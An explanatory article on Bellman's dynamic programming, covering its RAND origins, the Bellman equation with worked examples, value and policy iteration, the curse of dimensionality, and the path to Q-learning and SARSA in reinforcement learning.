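# Bellman's Dynamic Programming (1957) and its use in reinforcement learning and alignment theory

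## The book, and how it turns a decision problem into an equation

Dynamic programming is a mathematical method for making a series of decisions when each one changes the situation in which the next is made. The American mathematician Richard Bellman (1920–1984) developed it at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked for the US Air Force, and gave it a full treatment in *Dynamic Programming*, published by Princeton University Press in 1957. His method replaces the older approach of searching through whole plans with a single equation, now called the Bellman equation, in which the value of a situation depends on the value of the situations that can follow it. The equation is now standard in economics and control engineering, and it is the foundation of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from numerical reward.

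### The question Bellman met at RAND

Bellman was a tenured associate professor at Stanford when he went to RAND for the summer of 1949 and asked a colleague, Ed Paxson, what the organisation was interested in. Paxson suggested multistage decision processes. Bellman tells this story in his autobiography, which Dreyfus excerpts in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*. The suggestion reflected a military need to decide how much of a bombing force to use on each of several strikes, when aircraft were vulnerable and atomic bombs were scarce. Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, traces Bellman's early equations to a RAND project that compared bomber types and multi-strike attack plans.

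Computing the return from every possible sequence of allocations and taking the best is impractical, because ten options at each of twenty strikes give 10²⁰ sequences. The mathematician John Danskin, in a 1959 review excerpted in MacTutor's *Richard Bellman's Books*, pointed to a second defect: a plan of this kind rests on averages fixed in advance, so it cannot change in response to events during the campaign. If the third strike goes badly, the orders for the fourth stay the same.

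Bellman replaced the search for a complete plan with a new question, which Danskin phrased as "What do I do now?" In his 1954 paper *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman argued that the listing method demands too much information. Someone who always knows what to do next, given the current situation, never needs to know the later decisions in advance.

Bellman said he chose the name "dynamic programming" in the autumn of 1950 because the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, violently disliked the word "research". He wanted a name that would hide the mathematics and that not even a Congressman could object to. But Wilson did not take office until January 28, 1953, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Charles E. Wilson*, and Bellman had already published a paper called "On the theory of dynamic programming" in 1952. Perhaps he misremembered the official, or perhaps he began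 to worry about Wilson later and came to connect that worry with the name. The word "programming" can be explained without this story, since Klein notes that it was already the military's ordinary word for planning.

Bellman's 1957 book has eleven chapters. The first is about repeatedly dividing a resource between two uses, and the second adds chance. Chapters III and IV give the general form of such processes and prove existence and uniqueness theorems for their equations. The next six chapters cover applications: inventories, production with bottlenecks (two chapters), a continuous version of the problem with chance, the calculus of variations (finding a best curve), and games in several stages. The last chapter, about twenty pages on "Markovian decision processes", covers the model that reinforcement learning researchers later adopted.

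### From the principle to the equation

The *state* is everything about the system now that affects what its future can be. In the bombing campaign, it is the aircraft left and the targets still standing. A decision, or *action*, moves the system to a new state, either with certainty or by chance. A *policy* is a rule that gives the decision to take in each state. In 1954 Bellman first defines a policy as a sequence of decisions, but within a page he treats it as a rule of this kind, which is the meaning that lasted. The *reward* is the number received at one step, which Bellman calls the return from a stage.

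The whole method follows from the *principle of optimality*. Bellman wrote that, whatever state an optimal policy starts in and whatever it decides first, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the state that results. In other words, the best plan from the present state doesn't depend on how the system got there.

The simplest case for turning the principle into an equation is one where the outcome of every decision is certain and the return depends only on the final state. In this case, fₙ(s) denotes the best return obtainable from state s with n decisions left.

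1. Make some first decision, k. It turns the state s into a new state, Tₖ(s).
2. There are now n − 1 decisions left. By the principle they should be the best ones for the new state, and their return is, by definition, fₙ₋₁(Tₖ(s)).
3. Only the choice of k remains open, so choose the k that makes this number largest.

The result is Bellman's n-stage equation:

fₙ(s) = max over k of fₙ₋₁(Tₖ(s))

When only one decision is left, comparing the options directly gives f₁. The equation then gives f₂ from f₁, f₃ from f₂, and so on. If a decision determines only the probabilities of the next state, step 2 instead uses the average of fₙ₋₁ over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, before the comparison in step 3.

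Most problems pay out along the way and not only at the end. In the book's opening problem, for instance, someone splits an amount x into y and x − y, earns g(y) from one part and h(x − y) from the other, and has ay + b(x − y) left for the next round, where a and b lie between 0 and 1. The same reasoning now puts the earnings of the present round in front of the value of what follows:

f(x) = max over y of [g(y) + h(x − y) + f(ay + b(x − y))]

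Because the process never ends, the equation has no n. As many rounds remain tomorrow as today, so the same unknown f appears on both sides. Bellman calls this a functional equation, meaning that the unknown is a function rather than a number.

The modern form adds one ingredient, the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which reward is multiplied for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. Discounting keeps endless totals finite, since a reward of at most 1 per step can never add up to more than 1/(1 − γ), which here is 10. It also leaves the total easy to split:

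r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …)

The bracket on the right is a total of exactly the same kind, counted from the next state. Write V(s) for the largest expected total obtainable from state s. This V is the optimal *value function*; a value function in general gives the expected total of future reward from each state under some given policy, and the optimal one assumes the best policy. Write p(s′|s,a) for the chance that action a in state s leads to s′. Then the steps above give

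V(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. This is the *Bellman equation*. The notation p(s′|s,a) contains an assumption, that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A decision problem with this property is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP.

For finitely or countably many states and bounded rewards, solving the equation solves the original problem. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Light, 2026) proves that V is then the only bounded function that satisfies the equation, and that any policy which picks a maximising action in every state is optimal. The proof compares such a policy even with policies that use the entire history of the process, so a decision maker in an MDP loses nothing by ignoring the past. With a continuum of states, the proof needs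 extra conditions, because the function on the right-hand side can be too irregular to have a well-defined average. *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (Peng, Stachurski and Yang, 2026) reaches the same conclusions without discounting for many problems, chiefly by requiring that each policy have a single well-defined lifetime cost, to which repeated calculation converges from any first guess.

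### Two gold mines

The second chapter's problem involving chance is about gold mining, but it restates the bombing problem. One reviewer, Martin Beckmann, called it "obviously a military mission problem in disguise". Klein explains that the delicate mining machine stands for an expensive aircraft carrying an atomic bomb, and the gold stands for damage to two targets.

There are two mines, Anaconda with an amount x of gold and Bonanza with an amount y, and there is one machine. In Anaconda the machine works with probability p and brings up a fraction r of the gold there; otherwise it brings up nothing and breaks beyond repair. In Bonanza the probability is q and the fraction s. (These are Bellman's letters, and for this example they replace the meanings given above.) The owner chooses a mine, then chooses again if the machine has survived, and so on. With f(x, y) for the most gold the owner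 can expect, f(x, y) is the larger of

- Anaconda first: p[rx + f((1 − r)x, y)]
- Bonanza first: q[sy + f(x, (1 − s)y)]

There is no discount factor, but p and q have the same effect because they multiply later earnings by the probability that the machine is still working.

Put 100 units in each mine. Let Anaconda succeed with p = 0.8 and yield half its gold, and let Bonanza succeed with q = 0.6 and yield 80% of its gold. If there is time for one dig only, Bonanza is the better choice, with an expected yield of 0.6 × 80 = 48 against 0.8 × 50 = 40. Now allow two digs. After a successful dig in Anaconda the mines hold 50 and 100, and the best last dig is Bonanza, worth 48. After a successful dig in Bonanza they hold 100 and 20, and the best last dig is Anaconda, worth 40. So

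- Anaconda first: 0.8 × (50 + 48) = 78.4
- Bonanza first: 0.6 × (80 + 40) = 72

Anaconda, the mine with the smaller immediate yield, should come first. Both orders include the same two digs, but starting in Bonanza puts the second dig at a 40% risk, compared with only 20% when starting in Anaconda.

A general rule follows from swapping two neighbouring digs. Compare "Anaconda, Bonanza, then some continuation" with "Bonanza, Anaconda, then the same continuation". Either way the mines end up with (1 − r)x and (1 − s)y, and either way the machine survives both digs with probability pq, so the continuation is worth the same and cancels. What remains is prx + pqsy for Anaconda first and qsy + pqrx for Bonanza first. The former is larger exactly when prx(1 − q) > qsy(1 − p), which is to say when

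prx/(1 − p) > qsy/(1 − q)

Each side is the expected yield of a dig divided by the chance that it destroys the machine. For the two full mines the ratios are 40/0.2 = 200 and 48/0.4 = 120, so Anaconda comes first. A successful dig halves Anaconda's ratio or cuts Bonanza's to a fifth. An owner with no limit on the number of digs should therefore dig at Anaconda, then Bonanza, then Anaconda three times, then Bonanza again, and keep choosing the mine with the higher ratio for as long as the machine lasts. This policy has an expected yield of about 96.5 of the 200 units.

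The rule assumes that there will be later digs. On a known last dig, the machine's survival is worth nothing, so Bonanza is the better choice, with its 48. Bellman also reported that Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro had found a counterexample showing that such a simple rule does not extend to more complicated processes. The functional equation still holds for those processes, but its solution no longer has this simple form. The gold mine also mattered to Bellman because of how its solution could be stated. In his autobiography, as excerpted by Dreyfus, he recalled that the solution was easiest to state as an action rather than as a formula for f, which he had never seen before.

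### The reviews, and Foster's question

Reviewers of the 1957 book mostly admired it, but several identified the same weakness. Jack Kiefer, a statistician, observed in one of the reviews in the MacTutor collection that the principle makes the equation simple to write down, and that the real problem is solving it. Danskin thought it the most important book on mathematical methods in operations research for several years, but complained that it claimed too much. In a great many places, he said, Bellman states a problem as if he had solved it, sets up the equations, and then remarks that a large enough machine could deal with them. This criticism seems fair, and over the next two decades computing alone did not close the gap between setting up the equations and solving them.

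Kiefer also named Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz as predecessors, who had used the same approach in statistics to decide after each observation whether to stop sampling or go on. Klein adds Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak, who worked on inventories of spare parts for the US Navy, and Pierre Massé, a French engineer who had to decide each month during wartime how much water to release from hydroelectric reservoirs to save coal. Massé's rule was to release more water as long as using it now was worth more than its expected use later. The Bellman equation makes the same comparison of present and future. Bellman's contribution was to see that these were all one method and give it a general form.

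F. G. Foster wrote in the journal *Economica* that Bellman does not clearly state what a process must be like for the principle to apply, and that it would be interesting to see a process to which it does not. The book appeared to contain no such example. Bellman might not have minded this criticism much. When his RAND colleague Oliver Gross remarked that the principle was not rigorous, Bellman answered that it was "not even precise", and that a good principle should guide the intuition. But the vagueness caused problems. In *A new look at Bellman's principle of optimality*, Sniedovich (1986) argued that later writers had misconstrued the principle because they overlooked the special features of the model for which Bellman stated it.

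Trying to prove the principle answers Foster's question. Suppose an optimal policy's first decision leads to a state from which there is a better way to continue. Substituting that continuation would raise the total, so the policy could not have been optimal. This argument depends on two conditions. First, the better continuation must be available, and worth just as much, to someone who reached the state by this route, which means that the state must include all the history that matters. Second, an improvement in the later part must improve the whole. A total that separates by stage, such as a sum of rewards, guarantees this second condition.

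The first condition is easy to break. A driver with 10 units of fuel wants to get from a start through a junction to a destination in as few hours as possible (so the equation now takes a minimum instead of a maximum).

| Leg | Road | Hours | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to junction | fast | 1 | 7 |
| Start to junction | slow | 5 | 3 |
| Junction to destination | fast | 1 | 6 |
| Junction to destination | slow | 3 | 3 |

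The best feasible route is the fast road and then the slow one, which takes 4 hours and uses exactly 10 units. Slow and then fast takes 6 hours, and fast twice needs 13 units. If the state records only where the driver is, the best road from the junction is the fast one. The optimal route takes the slow road there, so the principle fails. The equation also fails, because it gives the junction a value of 1 hour and the start a value of 1 + 1 = 2 hours, for a plan that leaves the driver stranded.

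We can fix this by including the missing history in the state, so that each state consists of a place and the amount of fuel left. At the junction with 3 units, only the slow road is possible, so the value is 3 hours. With 7 units, the fast road is possible, so the value is 1 hour. The two options from the start therefore take 1 + 3 = 4 hours and 5 + 1 = 6 hours, and the minimum is 4 hours, which is correct. The junction is now several states, one for each fuel level, and each further variable multiplies the number of states again.

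When the second condition fails, adding variables to the state often helps too. A traveller who wants to arrive as near to noon as possible cannot add up scores for the separate legs, because whether a quick second leg is good or bad depends on how long the first one took. If the state includes the time, the score depends only on the final state, which is the form Bellman started from in 1954. Adding variables is harder when the environment responds to the policy itself and not only to the actions taken, a case that matters in alignment theory.

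Constraints on averages are a subtler case. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) examines an MDP, published by Moshe Haviv in 1996, that seems to violate the principle outright. From the initial state, the process goes with probability 0.5 to a first group of states, which it never leaves and where it earns nothing, and with probability 0.5 to a state y. At y, action a leads to a second group, where the process earns $10 a step, and action b leads to a third, where it earns $20 a step. Some states are bad, and the expected long-run share of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125. That share is 0.2 in the first group and 0.1 in the third. From the initial state, choosing b would give an expected share of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which breaks the constraint, so the optimal policy takes a. If the process starts at y, however, b gives a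 share of only 0.1 and earns twice as much as a, so the policy that is optimal from the initial state is not optimal from y.

Chong and colleagues reply that the problem at y has changed. The chance of landing in the first group has used up 0.1 of the allowance of 0.125. The remaining 0.025 belongs to a branch of probability 0.5, so the limit at y is 0.05, and under that limit a is optimal after all. This resembles the fuel tank, except that the driver burned the fuel on a road actually taken, while the allowance went to a branch that the process did not enter. It is odd that a misfortune which can no longer happen should still affect the choice. The opposite distortion also occurs. In another of their examples, a person limits the overall chance of going broke. If the probability of winning a lottery is below 1/11, the optimal policy for a winner is to squander the money, because such an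 unlikely branch hardly changes the average.

They conclude that the problem is how the constraint is written. Haviv had proposed that the limit should hold on every path, not just on average, but then no policy is feasible, because half the paths end in the first group under every policy. Chong and colleagues would impose the limit only on the second and third groups, where a decision has some influence. Action b is then optimal both from the beginning and from y.

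## Solving the equation by computer, and the curse of dimensionality

The equation is hard to solve even when every transition probability and reward is known, because the unknown V appears on both sides and the maximum makes the equation nonlinear. Bellman admitted in 1954 that his functional equations were mostly "analytically intransigent", and he used successive approximation instead, starting with a guess and improving it. He called this approximation in function space when the guess was a value function and approximation in policy space when it was a policy. Value iteration and policy iteration developed from these two methods.

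### Value iteration

The computer starts with any estimate of V, such as zero in every state. It puts this estimate into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation and takes the result as the new estimate. Revising one state's value this way is a *backup*, and backing up every state once is a *sweep*. The computer repeats the sweeps until the values settle.

Suppose there are two states and γ = 0.9. In state 1, staying pays 1 and moving to state 2 pays 0. State 2 pays 2 at every step for ever. This problem is small enough to solve by hand. State 2 is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so moving there from state 1 is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. Staying for ever is worth only 10, and staying once before moving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, so the true value of state 1 is 18. Value iteration from zero begins like this:

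| Sweep | Stay in state 1 | Move to state 2 | New V(1) | New V(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 5.42 |
| 4 | 4.078 | 4.878 | 4.878 | 6.878 |

Staying comes out ahead in the first two sweeps, and moving overtakes it in the third. Because the values start at zero, the nth sweep gives the best return with n steps left, as in Bellman's n-stage equation, and staying is better with only one or two steps left. But someone who stopped after two sweeps and always stayed would collect 10 instead of 18.

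After n sweeps, the estimate for state 2 is 20 × 0.9ⁿ below its true value of 20. From the third sweep on, the estimate for state 1 is below its true value of 18 by the same amount. Both errors first drop below 0.01 at sweep 73.

A short proof shows that this always works. Suppose two estimates, U and W, differ by at most d in any state, and back up the same state with each. For a given action, the immediate reward is the same and the averages of U and W over the next states differ by at most d, so the two totals differ by at most γd. This holds for every action, so the best totals also differ by at most γd. Now let W be the true V, which a sweep leaves unchanged. Each sweep therefore reduces the largest error in U to at most γ times its previous size. An operation with this property is called a *contraction*.

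Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use this argument to show that ln(initial error/ε)/(1 − γ) sweeps are enough to bring the error down to ε. In the example that is 10 × ln 2000, or about 76, close to the actual 73. The number of sweeps grows quickly as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, state 2 is worth 200 and the same accuracy takes 986 sweeps. With γ = 1, the argument does not guarantee convergence.

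In a real problem nobody knows V, so the error can't be measured directly. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a test that needs only the estimates: if a further sweep would change no value by more than ε(1 − γ), the error is at most ε. For an error of 0.01 in the example, the permitted change is 0.001, and the estimates first pass this test after 73 sweeps. He also shows that a policy that takes the best-looking action under values within ε of the truth loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ), which here is 0.18. In the example the policy actually loses nothing, because its choice had been right since the third sweep, when the estimate for state 1 was still 3.42.

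### Policy iteration

Seventy sweeps that change no decision are wasted if one wants the policy, as Bellman thought one usually does. He suggested that it may be wiser to approximate the policy than the return, and illustrated this with the problem of dividing an amount x into y and x − y. One starts with a guessed policy, "always choose y = 0", and works out its return, f₀. Substituting f₀ into the right-hand side of the equation and maximising over y gives f₁. Since y = 0 is still an option, f₁ cannot be lower than f₀, and by the same reasoning f₂ cannot be lower than f₁. The estimates therefore climb steadily towards the answer, which an arbitrary first guess at the return does not guarantee.

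After the first step, though, this is just value iteration with a good starting point. Ronald Howard's book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960) went further and worked out the full value of every new policy:

1. Evaluate the current policy. With the action in each state fixed, the maximum disappears from the equation, which leaves one linear equation per state.
2. In each state, choose the action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted expected value, using the values from step 1. Keep the old action if nothing beats it.
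3. Stop if no action has changed. Otherwise go back to step 1.

In the example, the calculation starts with the policy "stay", which has values of 10 in state 1 and 20 in state 2. In state 1, staying is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and moving is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the policy changes to "move". The new values are 18 and 20. Staying is now worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, which is still less than 18, so the calculation ends with the exact answer after one change of policy.

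A new policy is never worse than the old one, because taking the new action once and then going back to the old policy is at least as good from every state as following the old policy throughout. Taking the new actions twice before going back is at least as good as taking them once, and so on without limit. A finite problem has finitely many policies, and the procedure never returns to one it has left, so it must stop. When it stops, the final policy's values satisfy the Bellman equation.

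Policy iteration takes more work per round. With n states and k actions, one sweep of value iteration takes on the order of n²k operations, while solving n linear equations by ordinary elimination takes on the order of n³. Grand-Clément describes the usual compromise, modified policy iteration, which replaces the exact evaluation in step 1 with a few sweeps under the fixed policy.

### The curse of dimensionality

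All these computing requirements depend on the number of states. Bellman claimed that his method saved work compared with enumerating whole sequences of decisions. Enumeration produces a maximisation problem with one dimension for every stage, which he said "occasionally makes even a modern computing machine cringe". His method reduces this to the dimension of a single decision. The bombing campaign has 10²⁰ possible sequences, but if there are 100 possible states, the recursion needs only 20,000 calculations, one for each of the ten options in each state at each of the twenty stages. Doubling the number of strikes squares the number of sequences but only doubles the number of calculations in the recursion.

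This saving does not reduce the number of states. A table with 100 grid points for each variable has a million entries for three variables and 10¹² for six. At 8 bytes per value, the second table needs about 8 terabytes. Bellman called this exponential growth the *curse of dimensionality* in the preface to the 1957 book. The IBM 704, a leading scientific computer of the time, could hold about 32,000 numbers in its main memory, enough for two variables at this resolution but not three.

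Danskin's complaint about Bellman's appeals to a large enough machine was justified, because a memory a million times larger makes room for only three more variables. Computing time is an even bigger problem than storage. If any state can follow any other, a sweep over 10¹² states takes about 10²⁴ operations per action. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would take nearly twelve days for each action in each sweep.

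A coarser grid reduces the work but also the accuracy. In *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* (1989), Chee-Seng Chow and John Tsitsiklis showed that no deterministic method can avoid this trade-off in the worst case for problems with d continuous state variables and m continuous decision variables. They assumed that rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly, meaning that a small change in the inputs makes at most a proportionate change in the output. For a fixed discount factor, the number of evaluations needed to get every value within ε grows like (1/ε)²ᵈ⁺ᵐ. The exponent is 2d + m because the transition function depends on the present state, the next state and the decision. With too few evaluations, some region is always left unsampled, and the problem could be different there. For six state variables and one decision variable the exponent is 13, so halving the error multiplies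 the work by about 8,000.

This rules out a general deterministic method that avoids the curse, but not a randomized one. In *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality* (1997), the economist John Rust replaced the grid with randomly drawn states and did backups only at those states. The error of a random average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, whatever the dimension, and Rust proved that the expected work grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. The proof requires that the set of actions be finite and that the transition probabilities have a smooth density whose steepness does not grow too fast as variables are added.

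The last condition is very restrictive. If there are six variables and each can move only within a tenth of its range in one step, only about one in a million randomly drawn states is a possible successor of the present one, so a sample of reasonable size provides almost no information about the next state. Robert Bray made the general point in a 2022 comment on Rust's paper that the result requires all but a vanishing fraction of the state variables to behave almost like independent uniform draws. Few problems worth solving meet this requirement, since in most of them the present state matters because it persists.

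A more promising approach is to compute the value of only the present state instead of the whole table, which is enough to answer Danskin's question, "What do I do now?" Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng did this in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (2002). Their method samples a few possible next states for each action, repeats this from each sampled state, and backs the values up the resulting tree. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, the kind of growth that Bellman had removed. With two actions, ten samples for each and twenty steps, the last level of the tree has about 10²⁶ branches.

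Beck, Jentzen, Kleinberg and Kruse (2023), in *Nonlinear Monte Carlo Methods with Polynomial Runtime for Bellman Equations*, reduced this computation by using many samples for quick, rough calculations and few for slow, accurate ones. For finitely many actions and under regularity conditions, they proved that the computation grows polynomially with the number of variables and the accuracy required. This avoids the curse of dimensionality when solving for one state at a time, though a polynomial bound can still involve very large constants. In economics, at least, exact methods are still limited to small problems. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes that researchers must either choose such problems or shrink larger ones until they are small enough, and that a growing class of models is hard to shrink.

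### The equation as a linear program

For a finite table there is a third exact method. Replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with one inequality for each state and action, and look for the smallest values that satisfy them all:

minimise Σ V(s), subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every s and a

This is a *linear program*, which means minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Its solution is the true V because a sweep never raises values that satisfy the inequalities, and repeated sweeps bring those values to the true V, so they must start at or above it. In the two-state example the constraints are V(1) ≥ 1 + 0.9V(1), V(1) ≥ 0.9V(2) and V(2) ≥ 2 + 0.9V(2). The third gives V(2) ≥ 20 and the second then gives V(1) ≥ 18, so the minimum is V(1) = 18 and V(2) = 20.

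The sum has to include every state. Grand-Clément gives an example of what can go wrong if it includes only the starting state. With γ = 0.5, the start leads either to a state worth 1 or to a state worth 0.5. Minimizing the starting state's value doesn't force the second state's value down to 0.5, so the program may return 1 for it. The two choices then look equally good, and a policy that picks the second earns 0.25 instead of 0.5.

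The linear form lets results about linear programming carry over to MDPs. Leonid Khachiyan's 1979 work on the ellipsoid method showed how to solve linear programs in *weakly polynomial* time. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations may then grow with the number of digits in the data. A *strongly polynomial* algorithm has a bound that depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Whether one exists was the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of great open problems in mathematics. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated solution, which Faisal (2026) describes as a deterministic algorithm in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

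For MDPs, the new algorithm mainly improves how the running time depends on the discount factor γ. Changing γ from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds one digit to the data but makes value iteration need roughly ten times as many sweeps. Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for any fixed γ, but his bound also grows as γ approaches 1. The new algorithm's bound does not depend on γ. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists another new result close to Bellman's subject, a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. In these games, the equation takes a maximum in one player's states and a minimum in the other's.

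Neither algorithm removes the curse of dimensionality, because "polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. With six variables at 100 points each, the linear program has 10¹² unknowns and at least as many constraints, so even reading it is impractical for most purposes. An algorithm could instead work from a short description of the variables, but no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in the length of that description. Michael Littman proved this in 1997 by showing that planning in compactly described MDPs is complete for exponential time.

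### Fitting a function instead of filling a table

These limits apply to the worst case, and a particular value function may be much simpler. Bellman and his RAND colleague Stuart Dreyfus relied on this in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming* (1959). They proposed storing the coefficients of a polynomial instead of a table of values. At each stage, the computer works out the best return at a limited number of points, fits the coefficients to those returns and then discards the returns. When the next stage needs a value, the computer evaluates the polynomial. A general polynomial of degree three in six variables has 84 coefficients, while the table has 10¹² entries. Later researchers used neural networks instead of polynomials.

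The fit can produce a bad policy even when the calculation converges. In the two-state example, we can fit a single constant c to both states by averaging their backed-up values after each sweep. Staying in state 1 gives 1 + 0.9c and state 2 gives 2 + 0.9c, so the new constant is 1.5 + 0.9c, and repeated sweeps converge to c = 15. With that estimate, staying in state 1 is worth 14.5 and moving is worth 13.5. The resulting policy stays in state 1 forever and earns 10 instead of 18, because a single constant cannot represent state 2 as better than state 1, which is the only reason to move.

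## Reinforcement learning as dynamic programming without a known model

Value iteration and the other methods for solving the Bellman equation use known transition probabilities and rewards. An animal or robot in unfamiliar surroundings knows neither, and observes only its present state, the action it takes, the reward that follows and the next state.

### An agent inside the MDP

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Chris Watkins recalls how he connected this situation with Bellman's work. In 1987 he was working at Philips Research Labs in Surrey and had not finished his Cambridge doctorate. At a conference in California, Richard Sutton gave him a 1983 paper by Andrew Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson about a program that learned to balance a pole. The algorithm was simple and it worked, but it seemed unrelated to any existing theory. Watkins looked for a theory in the company library, which was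 luckily "small and a little out of date", and found *Applied Dynamic Programming* (1962), by Bellman and Dreyfus.

The book contained the theory Watkins wanted, but only for MDPs that were fully known. He asked whether a small agent inside the MDP, exploring one state at a time, could learn an optimal policy, and how much it would have to remember. His thesis of May 1989 treated reinforcement learning as "incremental dynamic programming", in which the agent revises its estimates a little after every step.

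Sutton and Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, describes optimal control, which includes Bellman's work, and the psychology of trial and error as two traditions that had developed mostly separately. The second goes back to Edward Thorndike's observation that animals tend to repeat actions that had satisfying results. Trial and error explains why an agent should try things, but not how a late reward should affect the choice of an early action. Value functions serve that purpose. Paul Werbos had been arguing since 1977, before Watkins's work, for combining learning and dynamic programming, and had proposed a method he called heuristic dynamic programming. Watkins found a particularly simple rule that needed no model.

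### Q-learning

An agent could instead estimate the model by counting how often each action leads to each state, and then solve the equation for the estimated MDP. Chi and colleagues point out that a model learned this way can be reused for new tasks. The model can also be large. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10 million transition probabilities to estimate.

Watkins's agent stores 10,000 numbers in that case, one for each state and action. The *Q-value* Q(s,a) is the expected total of future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The value of a state is its largest Q-value, so the Bellman equation becomes

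Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

An agent that knows V but not the transition probabilities can't tell which action is best, whereas an agent that knows Q just picks the action with the largest number. The new form also puts the maximum inside the average. The right-hand side is now an average over next states, so a single observed transition gives an unbiased sample of it, for whatever estimates of Q the agent currently has. One sample may be far from the average, so the agent moves its estimate only a fraction α of the way:

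Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

*Q-learning* is a form of *temporal-difference learning*, the method Sutton published in 1988. In temporal-difference learning, a learner corrects a prediction using a later prediction instead of waiting for the final outcome. Using one estimate to correct another is called *bootstrapping*.

In the two-state example, the agent can stay in state 1 for a reward of 1 or move to state 2, where rewards are higher, for no immediate reward. Suppose the agent's estimates are 10 for staying, 6 for moving and 12 for state 2, and that α = 0.5. It moves, receives 0 and arrives in state 2. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which is 4.8 above the old estimate, so the new estimate for moving is 6 + 0.5 × 4.8 = 8.4. The true values are 17.2 for staying and 18 for moving. To learn that moving is better, the agent must keep trying it while it still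 looks worse, and must also spend time in state 2.

Watkins had sketched a proof that the estimates converge. Peter Dayan noticed that it did not establish convergence with probability 1, and the two published a corrected proof in 1992. It applies when the estimates are stored in a table, rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. For each state and action, the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as they do for α = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The infinite sum ensures that the agent can correct any initial error, and the finite sum of squares ensures that the noise eventually averages out.

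The theorem does not guarantee fast convergence. In state 2, with an initial estimate of 0 and step sizes of 1/n, halving the error takes about 500 visits, and reducing it below 0.01 takes more than 10³² visits. Value iteration needed 73 sweeps. Step sizes that shrink more slowly, such as 1/n⁰·⁸, also satisfy the theorem and reduce the 10³² visits to about a million. Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour proved in 2003 that this difference between step sizes holds generally.

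*SARSA*, which Gavin Rummery and Mahesan Niranjan introduced in 1994, replaces the best next action with the one actually taken:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

SARSA is named for the data it uses: state, action, reward, state, action. Suppose the agent stays in state 1, receives 1, and then moves as an experiment. Q-learning uses the target 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and leaves the estimate for staying at 10. SARSA uses the estimate for moving, so its target is 1 + 0.9 × 8.4 = 8.56, and it lowers the estimate for staying to 9.28. SARSA is *on-policy* because it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its experiments. Q-learning is *off-policy* because it can learn about the optimal policy from data that another policy produced.

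Sutton and Barto show the practical effect with an example in which an agent walks near a cliff and takes a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and the agent sometimes falls off. SARSA finds a longer path further from the edge and collects more reward during learning. The difference between the two methods also matters when people interrupt a learning agent.

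### Slow, inflated and divergent values

If the only reward is at the end of a corridor, the first success changes only the value of the last step. The next success changes the step before it, so a corridor of 100 steps needs about 100 successes before the start has any value. Watkins illustrates this with a half-finished run on a grid of 500 by 500 cells, in which value spreads slowly outward from the target in irregular branches. The visit counts show that the agent habitually follows paths that are far from optimal. Higher initial value estimates would encourage exploration, but in a large problem the agent would explore far too much. Watkins concludes that reinforcement learning "only provides half an algorithm" and that the other half is the control of exploration.

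Taking the maximum of estimated values causes a different error, overestimation. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger estimate is 1 three times out of four, so on average it is 0.5 instead of 0. With ten actions the average is 0.998. Bootstrapping then passes this inflation back to earlier states, so predicted values exceed the rewards the agent later collects. Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) reduces the problem by keeping two sets of estimates, one to choose the next action and the other to value it.

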